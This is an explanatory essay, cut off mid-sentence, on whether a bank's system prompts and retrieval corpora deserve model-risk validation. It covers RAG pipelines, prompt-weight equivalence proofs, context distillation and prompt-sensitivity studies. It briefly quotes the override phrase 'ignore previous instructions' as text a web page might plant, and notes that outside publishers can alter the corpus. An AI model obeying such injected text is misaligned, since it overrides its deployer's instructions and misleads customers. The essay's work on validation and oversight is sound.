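# Should system prompts and retrieval corpora be validated like models?

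## What system prompts, retrieval corpora and model validation are

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an organisation places before every conversation with a language model. A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that software searches for passages to show the model along with the user's question. Model validation, a discipline from banking, is a documented check that a model performs as intended and that the people relying on it know its limits. Organisations that deploy language models often test the model carefully before launch, then let staff edit the prompt and the documents week by week with far less scrutiny. Whether that difference makes sense depends first on what each component contributes to an answer.

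### How a deployed assistant produces an answer

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learned in training and that stay fixed while it is in use. They produce nothing until the model has text to work on. That text is the context, which in the glossary of *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) takes in the system prompt, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the output of any tools. From the context the model computes a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. In symbols, each new token $y_t$ comes from the distribution

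$$P(y_t \mid s, r, h, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $r$ for the retrieved passages, $h$ for the conversation and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. Weights and context enter the same calculation, so nobody can test the weights alone. Every test puts some text in the context, and strictly speaking its result holds for the weights together with that text.

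Developers train models to rank the parts of the context. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes an instruction hierarchy with the system prompt at the top, the user's messages below it, and text from tools such as web search at the bottom. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the model should carry on as before. Training makes models tend to follow this ranking, but they don't always do so.

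Most of what companies write in system prompts is routine. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyses 407 prompts from 62 vendors and finds that they devote much more text to operational specification than to values or rules about refusing. The prompts came from public collections of leaked and reconstructed text, which may be a skewed sample, but a comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves gave a similar result.

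### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The example here is an invented bank whose website has a customer assistant that runs on a rented model. The two-page system prompt sets the tone, lists the products the assistant may discuss, forbids personal investment advice and tells the assistant when to hand over to a human. The retrieval corpus holds 40,000 documents. Most are the bank's own fee schedules, product terms and help pages, but some come from outside, such as a travel insurer's policy booklets and a card network's rules on disputed payments. Including outside material is realistic, since *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists chatbots that summarise third-party research among banks' uses of generative AI.

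A customer asks a bank's AI system what it costs to withdraw cash abroad with a debit card. The model's training data may not have included this bank's fees, so the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which it fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages, or "chunks". Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline to resemble those in industry and cut one of their two document sets into passages of 128 tokens, each sharing 25 tokens with the next. If the bank's documents average 2,000 tokens, those settings give about 20 passages per document and 800,000 in all. Splitting can ruin an answer by separating a fact from the words needed to find it. In one of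 Leung and colleagues' cases, a passage explained that "the country" faces the ocean where most typhoons form, but the word "Philippines" was in a different passage, so the search for typhoons in the Philippines missed it. A search for an account's fees would miss a fee table separated from the account's name in the same way. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a check, made before any search begins, of whether the correct answer survives the splitting.

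Next, an embedding model, which is a separate and much smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The vectors in *A Systems-Level Analysis* have 384 numbers each. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores all the vectors.

When the customer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$, and the database looks for the passage vectors $d$ closest to it. A common measure is cosine similarity,

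$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Databases usually run an approximate search, as *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) describes, because comparing the question with all 800,000 passages would take too long. Leung and colleagues kept the best eight.

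Many systems then use a second model, called a re-ranker, to reorder the passages. Each passage's vector is computed before anyone asks the question, so similarity is only a "coarse proxy for relevance", in the words of *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). The re-ranker reads the question and the passages together. This is more accurate but much slower, so it is run only on the few passages that the first search returned. Leung and colleagues used one to cut eight passages to five. The gain varies. Re-ranking made little measurable difference in *A Systems-Level Analysis*, where the re-ranker relied on nearly the same similarity signal as the first search.

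Finally, software joins the surviving passages to the question and places them in the context, below the system prompt. Leung and colleagues' prompt told the model to answer from the passages, cite the document, and say so if it didn't know rather than make something up. Five passages of 128 tokens come to about 480 words, so the model receives roughly a page of text from 40,000 documents. A single wrong document therefore affects only the few answers for which the search selects it, but it may determine their content.

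Many of the errors that Leung and colleagues examined began in these steps. Their system got 832 of 3,108 English questions wrong. The researchers checked 406 of those by hand, confirmed 377 as errors, and traced 284 of these to splitting, search or re-ranking, which all happen before the language model writes its answer. They attributed each error to the earliest faulty step, which biases the count towards early steps, and they used a small model from 2024, so the error rate can't be applied to current systems. Their follow-up is better evidence that these steps matter. They changed how the software split documents and how many passages it passed on, without changing the model's weights, and the number of wrong answers fell to 534. Somebody at the bank can also change the length and number of passages, and these settings are part of neither the prompt nor the documents.

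### Who can change each component

Changing weights takes training data, computing power and specialist staff, so in practice the developer does it, or a customer with the means to train the model further. A system prompt is ordinary text. Neumann and colleagues stress that several parties can edit it at any moment, with immediate effect and without users seeing the change. They reproduce edits that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, made to one of its prompts on three dates between 9 and 15 July 2025, adding and removing lines on political incorrectness, humour and independence from the company's own views. A corpus is more open still, since anyone who can publish a page to it can alter what the assistant reads. For the invented bank the arrangement looks like this:

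| Component | Who can change it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's vendor | Two or three times a year |
| System prompt | Five people on the digital team | Most weeks |
| Documents from inside the bank | About 200 staff in product, legal and marketing | Daily |
| Documents from outside | The insurer, the card network and other publishers | Whenever they publish; a nightly job copies new versions |
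| Conversation | The customer | With every message |

The bank spends most of its testing effort on the top row, which the fewest people can touch.

### What "validated like a model" means in banking

Banks have long relied on models to price loans, estimate losses and set capital, and their supervisors made checking those models a formal discipline. The classic statement of that discipline is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps its main elements but is not binding and does not cover generative AI. Both texts divide validation into three kinds of work.

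One part of validation is a review of conceptual soundness, in which validators examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the evidence behind each choice. The 2011 text recommends sensitivity analysis here, which means changing an input slightly and checking whether the output stays within the expected range. A large jump can indicate an unstable model. For the bank's assistant, a validator would ask why each line of the prompt is there, why each class of document is in the corpus, and how the answers change when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning.

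Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For a credit model, this means comparing predicted defaults with real ones, preferably from a period the developers did not use to build it. Under the 2011 text, developers who adjust a model run the old and new versions against the same outcomes, much like a software regression test. A chatbot's answer rarely has an outcome in this sense. For RAG, Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead check whether the retrieved passages support each statement in the answer, whether the answer fits the question, and whether the passages were relevant and sufficient. The bank could also check the fees a chatbot quotes against the current fee schedule, which is about the closest available substitute for a real outcome.

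The third kind of work, ongoing monitoring, continues for as long as the model is in use, because markets and customers can move outside the conditions the model was built for. The 2011 text includes change control as part of monitoring. Only approved people should be able to change the code, and every change should be logged. Staff should also keep checking that data from inside and outside the bank are accurate and complete.

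All of this calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC tied it to incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's 2026 version lists expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing within the organisation to bring about change. A reviewer who cannot read a test report, or whom the product team can ignore, does not provide effective challenge. The 2011 text suggests judging influence by whether models have changed because of validators' findings. It also warns against relying on a model's users for criticism, since they are less likely to question a result that favours them.

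In the 2011 text, a model consists of an input component, a processing component and a reporting component, and validation applies to all three. Someone who says that a bank validates its language model but not the prompts and documents supplied to it is using "model" more narrowly than bank supervisors did. The match is imperfect, because both texts define models as methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a chatbot mostly produces prose. But by analogy with banking practice, excluding the inputs from validation needs a justification.

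### Three questions and three answers on offer

Asking whether prompts and corpora should be "validated like models" runs together three questions that need not have the same answer.

Whether system prompts and retrieval corpora should be validated like models depends partly on whether changes to them matter as much as changes to the weights. If prompt edits mostly adjust tone, formally reviewing each one wastes skilled people's time. But if one sentence can reverse how the assistant treats a complaint, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how carefully it should be reviewed.

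Validation normally comes before first use, on the assumption that tests will reveal the important faults. That assumption may not hold for changes to system prompts and retrieval corpora. The hypothetical bank cannot list every question its customers will ask, and a bad document may be retrieved for only one question in ten thousand. Where tests before release miss most faults, money is better spent on monitoring and on ways to undo a change quickly.

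Having an outside reviewer check each change takes time. If the reviewer needed four weeks per change and took one change at a time, the digital team could edit its prompt 13 times a year instead of about 50. Known errors would stay live while their fixes waited for review.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at the US bank Wells Fargo but write in their own names, propose the scheme closest to full validation. It treats the choice of prompt as part of the model's specification, so independent validators review the reasons for that choice before approving the system. Staff retest the implementation after any change to the model, its data source or the environment it runs in. If replacing one document counts as a change of data source, staff would have to retest every time the nightly copy of the insurer's booklets brought in a changed booklet.

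Ordinary software practice is less demanding. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends version control that records every change to a prompt and access controls that prevent unauthorised edits. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) likewise treats prompt management as tracking versions and linking each prompt to the requirements and code it serves. A good software team would add regression tests and a quick way to restore the previous version. All of this is easy enough to apply to every edit, but the person who approves a change usually works closely with the person who made it.

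The remaining answer is to scale the checks to the risk. Bank guidance already does this to a degree by requiring closer scrutiny of models that matter more to the business. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November, announced a framework that applies the idea to generative AI ("super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI in general). The framework covers customer service, among other uses. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls and independent validation could increase with the consequences of failure, however simple or advanced the technology. A crude rule-based program that can start payments may need more checking than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. If the same principle applied to single edits, a colleague could approve a new greeting in the bank's prompt, while an independent reviewer would check a change to the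 line on investment advice. This would save a lot of effort, provided that staff can tell a consequential edit from a trivial one by reading it.

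## What theory and internal measurements say about prompts and weights

Prompts and weights are less distinct mathematically than they seem. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that, in the standard building block of a language model, adding text to the context gives exactly the same output as leaving the text out and changing one weight matrix. This weakens the justification organisations usually give for testing weights more strictly than prompts, which is that the weights are the model, whereas a prompt is only something the model reads.

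### A prompt written as a change of weights

Most language models are stacks of similar units called transformer blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer mixes information from the rest of the context into the token that the model is processing, and produces a vector. A small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then takes only that vector as input and first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. In the simplest version of the block, the context can influence the output only by changing that vector.

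Let $A(x)$ be that vector for a token $x$ when some piece of text $C$ is absent, and $A(C,x)$ the vector when it is present. $C$ can be a whole system prompt or one sentence of it. The text changes the vector by $\delta A = A(C,x) - A(x)$. To get the same result without the text, somebody would have to add a matrix $\Delta W$ to the weights such that

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x), \quad\text{that is,}\quad \Delta W\,A(x) = W\,\delta A$$

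Many matrices satisfy this as long as $A(x)$ is not zero. Dherin and colleagues pick the smallest, meaning the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum. The smallest one does nothing to vectors at right angles to $A(x)$, because any effect there would add to its size without helping to meet the condition. It must therefore be some column $u$ multiplied by the row $A(x)^T$. Putting $u\,A(x)^T$ into the condition gives $u\,\lVert A(x)\rVert^2 = W\,\delta A$, and so

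$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^T}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

The product of a column and a row has rank one, which means all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rest of the MLP now receives the same numbers as it would with the text present, so the output is the same.

Two dimensions are enough to check this by hand, although real models use thousands. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A(C,x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

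The prompt has added $\delta A = (0,1)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(0,3)$, and $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ is 1, so

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With the prompt, the original weights turn $(1,1)$ into $(2,3)$. Without it, the patched weights turn $(1,0)$ into $(2,3)$ as well.

Now suppose a customer asks something else, and attention produces $A(x')=(0,1)$. The patched and original matrices both give $(0,3)$, so the patch has no effect on this query. But the prompt may well affect it. If the prompt also moves this vector to $(1,1)$, matching the prompt's effect takes a different patch, with a 2 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. A prompt therefore corresponds to a separate weight change for every token of every conversation.

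Real blocks also carry attention's output around the MLP and add it back afterwards, so some of the context's influence never passes through $W$. Dherin and colleagues absorb that part by changing a bias, a vector of weights that the block adds at the end. They checked the result in a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, where supplying the context and changing the weights gave outputs that differed by about a millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the proof to any position in the text, any block, and the usual placement of normalisation layers, but they also test it only on regression.

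Many modern models have no such bias. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) prove that other weights can serve the same purpose in the Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral designs. They also asked Google's Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and computed a new patch to the weights for each token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model picked the same token as the prompted model every time. With the 16-bit numbers common in practice, rounding errors cut agreement to 87.5%, and a more stable formula restored it to 100%.

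### What the equivalence leaves open

An organisation can't defend lighter checks on prompts by arguing that only weights determine behaviour. But the theorem doesn't show whether a prompt change will alter the answer, or by how much. It requires only a vector that changes with the context and a matrix that multiplies it, so it holds even for an untrained network with random weights, and even a deleted comma has a patch. The patch in the example is nearly as large as $W$ (3 against 3.6, by the square root of the summed squares), but only because the numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic. In a real model, a large patch might leave the most likely token unchanged, while a small one could change a close choice between "may" and "may not".

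Dherin and colleagues also describe each token of context as a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. They concede that any series of additions can be written that way. Their better evidence is a regression experiment that compared the implied patches with ordinary training on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. However, that model was learning from worked examples, while a system prompt consists mainly of instructions.

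The patch also lasts only as long as the context. If the bank from the previous section restores last week's prompt, its next conversation runs on last week's system. Undoing training requires a saved copy of the old weights and a new deployment, which the vendor may control. Easy reversal is a good reason to treat prompt changes differently from weight changes, at least where a wrong answer does no lasting harm before somebody notices it.

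### Training a prompt into the weights

A single permanent patch can only approximate a prompt's effect. In the worked example, adding the two patches gives weights that are correct for both queries, but a third query with $A(x'')=(1,1)$ gives $(4,6)$. If the prompt would have moved that vector to $(1,2)$, the correct result would be $(2,6)$. Dherin and colleagues instead fit one compromise patch to as many as 100 sample queries. In a one-layer regression model, its errors on new queries shrank as the sample grew. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops the same approach, because patches that must be recomputed for every token are impractical to store.

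A more established method is context distillation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it as training in which one model is both a "teacher" that has the prompt and a "student" that doesn't. The method dates to at least 2021, when Askell and colleagues trained a fixed text into a model, according to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026).

In the version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student first answers a question without the prompt. The teacher reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes how likely each possible token was at every point. Training then adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

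$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the student's answer, $c$ the prompt and $\pi$ a model's probabilities for the next token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when student and teacher give every token the same probability. Ye and colleagues did this with one prompt for medical exam questions and another for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. They tested each on 500 held-out items:

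| Task | Model | Accuracy with no prompt | Prompt in context | Prompt trained into weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

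If the bank trained its two-page prompt into a copy of its model, its validators would review the new weights. They would not review the same two pages used as a system prompt, even though the pages were written to produce the same behaviour. This difference is hard to justify if validation is about what customers are told.

Prompting a model and training the prompt into its weights don't have identical effects, though. The distilled models beat the prompted ones in all six comparisons, probably because training also exposed them to extra questions from the same datasets. Training can also damage unrelated skills. When Ye and colleagues trained the safety prompt into a small model, their own method preserved its original score on medical questions, while an older form of distillation left it about four points lower. Validators of new weights therefore have to check for harm to skills unrelated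 to the intended change. Text in the context can do harm too. When the researchers put a model's earlier maths solutions into its context unedited, its accuracy on new problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%.

Training can also move documents into weights. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns a document into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, by training on synthetic questions and answers about the document. With 270 training documents and a small model, one variant or another of the method came first on each of the ten datasets tested. If such methods spread, a bank could move a fee schedule from its retrieval corpus into weights without changing its wording.

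### What a prompt cannot do

Theorists reach different answers about whether prompts can do everything that training can, depending on what they hold fixed. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. In that construction, the weights work like a computer and the prompt like its program. But the proof is about a transformer designed for this purpose.

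Other proofs establish limits on what prompts can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that a one-layer transformer cannot fit with any prompt, however long. The prompts in that proof are lists of trainable numbers, which are more flexible than words. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can take only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, regardless of the prompt's length.

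*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts made of ordinary text. It proves that no fixed transformer can solve every task by prompting if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the answer's length. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses its influence over the later parts of the answer. A sufficiently long prompt swamps the question, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. These results concern extremes and don't give the lengths at which a commercial model would reach them. The paper also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, so a validator can't reasonably demand proof that a prompt is the best available.

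These limits matter most to someone who wants a model to do many new things correctly. They offer little protection against a bad edit, because an edit can make an assistant misquote one fee while staying well within them.

Yu and colleagues' result on testing is more directly useful. Suppose a team adjusts a prompt until it does well on $N$ test questions. To guarantee that its success rate on all questions lies within $\varepsilon$ of its test score, with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

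$$N \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $L$ is the prompt's maximum length in tokens and $T$ the size of the vocabulary. For the bank's prompt of about 1,300 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 12 million questions. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length at once, including one that somebody has fitted to the test. Yu and colleagues prove that the dependence on length is unavoidable in the worst case. If the team instead settles the prompt first and then draws fresh questions, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only about 185. That is a strong argument for letting someone other than the prompt's author keep the test questions.

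### Measuring what prompts change inside a model

Since the theory gives no sizes, some researchers have measured them. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, put 100 general questions to 17 open models under 20 system prompts, and again with no system prompt. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. At each layer, which here means one transformer block, they compared the activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA):

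$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the activations with and without the prompt, one row per token, after subtraction of the average row. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tokens stand in the same geometric relation to one another in both runs. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so noise alone would rarely cross that line. (They put the line 300 standard deviations below the average, but their own figures give about 16.)

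Averaged over the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, the kinds of prompt differed widely:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
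| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The order was the same in the largest models. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, for instance, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Length did not explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average. Usama and Chang conclude that models register a safety instruction without acting on it deeply, and that this helps explain why users can persuade models to break their rules.

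These percentages are a poor guide to risk. A bank that followed them would review a change of tone more carefully than a change to its line on investment advice. The model was asked general questions about facts, reasoning and creative writing, so a safety instruction had little bearing on its answers. One of the four "safety" prompts told the model that it had no restrictions, yet its pattern across the layers correlated at 0.997 with that of the restrictive prompts. Because the measure scores opposite instructions almost identically, it can't show which way an edit changes the model's behavior.

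CKA may also miss the kind of change a safety prompt makes, because it subtracts the average row and so removes any shift that is the same for every token. Usama and Chang cite earlier work finding that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. A safety prompt that shifted every token equally along that direction would leave the score at 1. Consistent with this explanation, Usama and Chang also found that a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activations at every layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average.

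The researchers found evidence that the altered layers matter. On ten programming questions, they replaced the activations in the five most altered layers with those from the run without a prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than the same replacement in the five least altered layers. They measured output by the share of lines that looked like code, so the test mainly concerns format.

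The link to behaviour in general is weaker. Usama and Chang report a correlation of 0.761 between the share of altered layers and the size of the behavioural effect, but they calculated it across the 17 models. It shows that models whose layers change more also vary their answers more from prompt to prompt, which doesn't mean that a prompt that alters few layers has little effect. Usama and Chang also measured behaviour with ROUGE-L, a score that counts the words two answers share in the same order. "Withdrawing cash abroad costs £2 per transaction" and the same sentence with £20 share six of their seven words, so a tenfold error counts as a small change. A polite rewording with the right fee could count as a large one.

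The differences between models are more useful to a bank. Across all the prompts, the share of altered layers ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. These are older open models, and the figures can't be applied to current commercial ones. But if the same words can alter such different shares of layers in different models, a prompt that passed its tests on one model needs testing again when the vendor supplies another.

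*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) provides more detail than a single similarity score by fitting one geometric map from a model's activations under one prompt to those under another. It then checks on new inputs whether the map reproduces the change in behaviour. Like CKA, this requires access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents its model usually doesn't have. Such a bank has to test an edit by putting questions to the edited system and checking the answers.

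## Controlled experiments on prompt wording

In many experiments, researchers have kept the model fixed, changed the words around a question and compared the answers. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning usually shifts a recent model's average accuracy by only a few points, although more individual answers change than the average suggests. But changing what the prompt tells the model to do can shift its behaviour by more than 50 points.

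### Changes of format

The best-known early result on prompt sensitivity comes from Sclar and colleagues, who varied only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that they found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. The 76-point gap is a worst case, and the models tested are now several generations old.

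Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still found large gaps two years later, in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Many test prompts show the model a few worked examples before the real question. The researchers tried 30 characters, such as commas and hashes, as separators between the examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o, a commercial model, scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

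The gap makes the GPT-4o result look more alarming than it is. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation falls below 6 points. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising Qwen's score by 14.2 points. A bank that puts sample answers in its system prompt also chooses a separator, probably without thinking about it, and its main risk is making an unlucky choice that nobody tests.

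### Right answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the sensitivity in such experiments comes from how answers are scored. In many multiple-choice tests, the scoring software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, rather than checking a written answer. For open questions, it often counts matching words. A new template can lead a model to express the right answer in a form that the software marks as wrong.

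To find out how often this happens, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each under 12 templates. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where conventional scoring was available, they compared it with scoring by a judge model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and checked whether the two answers meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's conventional scores ran from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge.

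The judge also made comparisons between models more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. For the four open models, the judge raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. (With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the figure from 1 to 0.8.) On a mathematics benchmark, agreement was already 0.96 with conventional scoring, because the scoring software recognises equivalent expressions. The remedy is therefore careful marking, which doesn't always require a judge model.

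This is a strong objection to the older literature, but wording still affects individual answers. Hua and colleagues had human raters mark answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, with answers from one model per benchmark. For 27% of questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 12% on a test of short factual questions and 48% on GPQA Diamond.

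A question counts towards the 27% if just one of 12 templates makes a difference, so the figure overstates the effect of a single edit. The raters' agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, gives a better idea of that effect. Its definition is

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often two templates disagree about whether the model got a question right, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. With only two possible marks, $D_e$ cannot exceed one half. Kappa was 0.813 over all the benchmarks, so $D_o$ is at most $0.5 \times 0.187$, or about 9%. Replacing one template with another therefore changed the mark on no more than about one question in eleven, and most of those changes cancelled out in the average. That is reassuring for somebody who ranks models. A bank has more reason to worry, since a customer who gets a wrong fee gains nothing from another customer's getting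 a right one.

### Judge models are sensitive too

Handing the marking to a judge model helps only if the judge is steady. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items with human labels. Each judge received the same item under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also received an instruction a second time without any change, because a model can disagree with itself by chance. The researchers then subtracted one rate of agreement from the other:

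$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict twice, either across two wordings of the prompt (para) or on an exact repeat (rep). For example, when Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions and 79.2% of the time under reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

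Across all judges consistent enough to measure, the average loss was 18.1 points for rating coherence, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the response that people preferred and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for that, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above their threshold of two points. Coherence remained the worst task when the researchers reduced its five-point ratings to two categories, so the scale doesn't explain the poor result.

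It is hard to say how far this undermines Hua and colleagues' findings, because none of the four tasks matches theirs. Their judge was given the correct answer, which leaves less room for opinion. Their human raters mostly agreed with it, and a second judge model gave nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge. However, they did not test the judge with reworded instructions. On present evidence, a judge that compares a quoted fee with the fee schedule should be fairly steady under rewording, while one that rates an answer's helpfulness from one to five probably isn't. If the bank rewords the judge's instructions between two rounds of testing, it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the assistant or the judge.

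Even specialists find it hard to write two instructions that mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable.

### Newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, extend the evidence to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with six open models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that left the right answer unchanged. The table gives, for each kind of change, the fall in accuracy under the most damaging variant, in percentage points:

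| Model | Typos, missing words, stray spaces | Quotation marks or blank space around the question | Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The abstract's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, matches the smallest Llama model's result when the question was in quotation marks. The typo results are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary prompt edits, because the software gave every word an even chance of being misspelled, and a colleague would catch a system prompt with that many errors. Paraphrase is the closest in the table to a routine edit. It barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score but lowered GPT-5's by nearly six points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.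 The scoring software counted only an answer letter inside a specified pair of tags, so some of these losses may be the marking errors that Hua and colleagues describe.

Romanou and colleagues also measure what an average conceals. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under some wording and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

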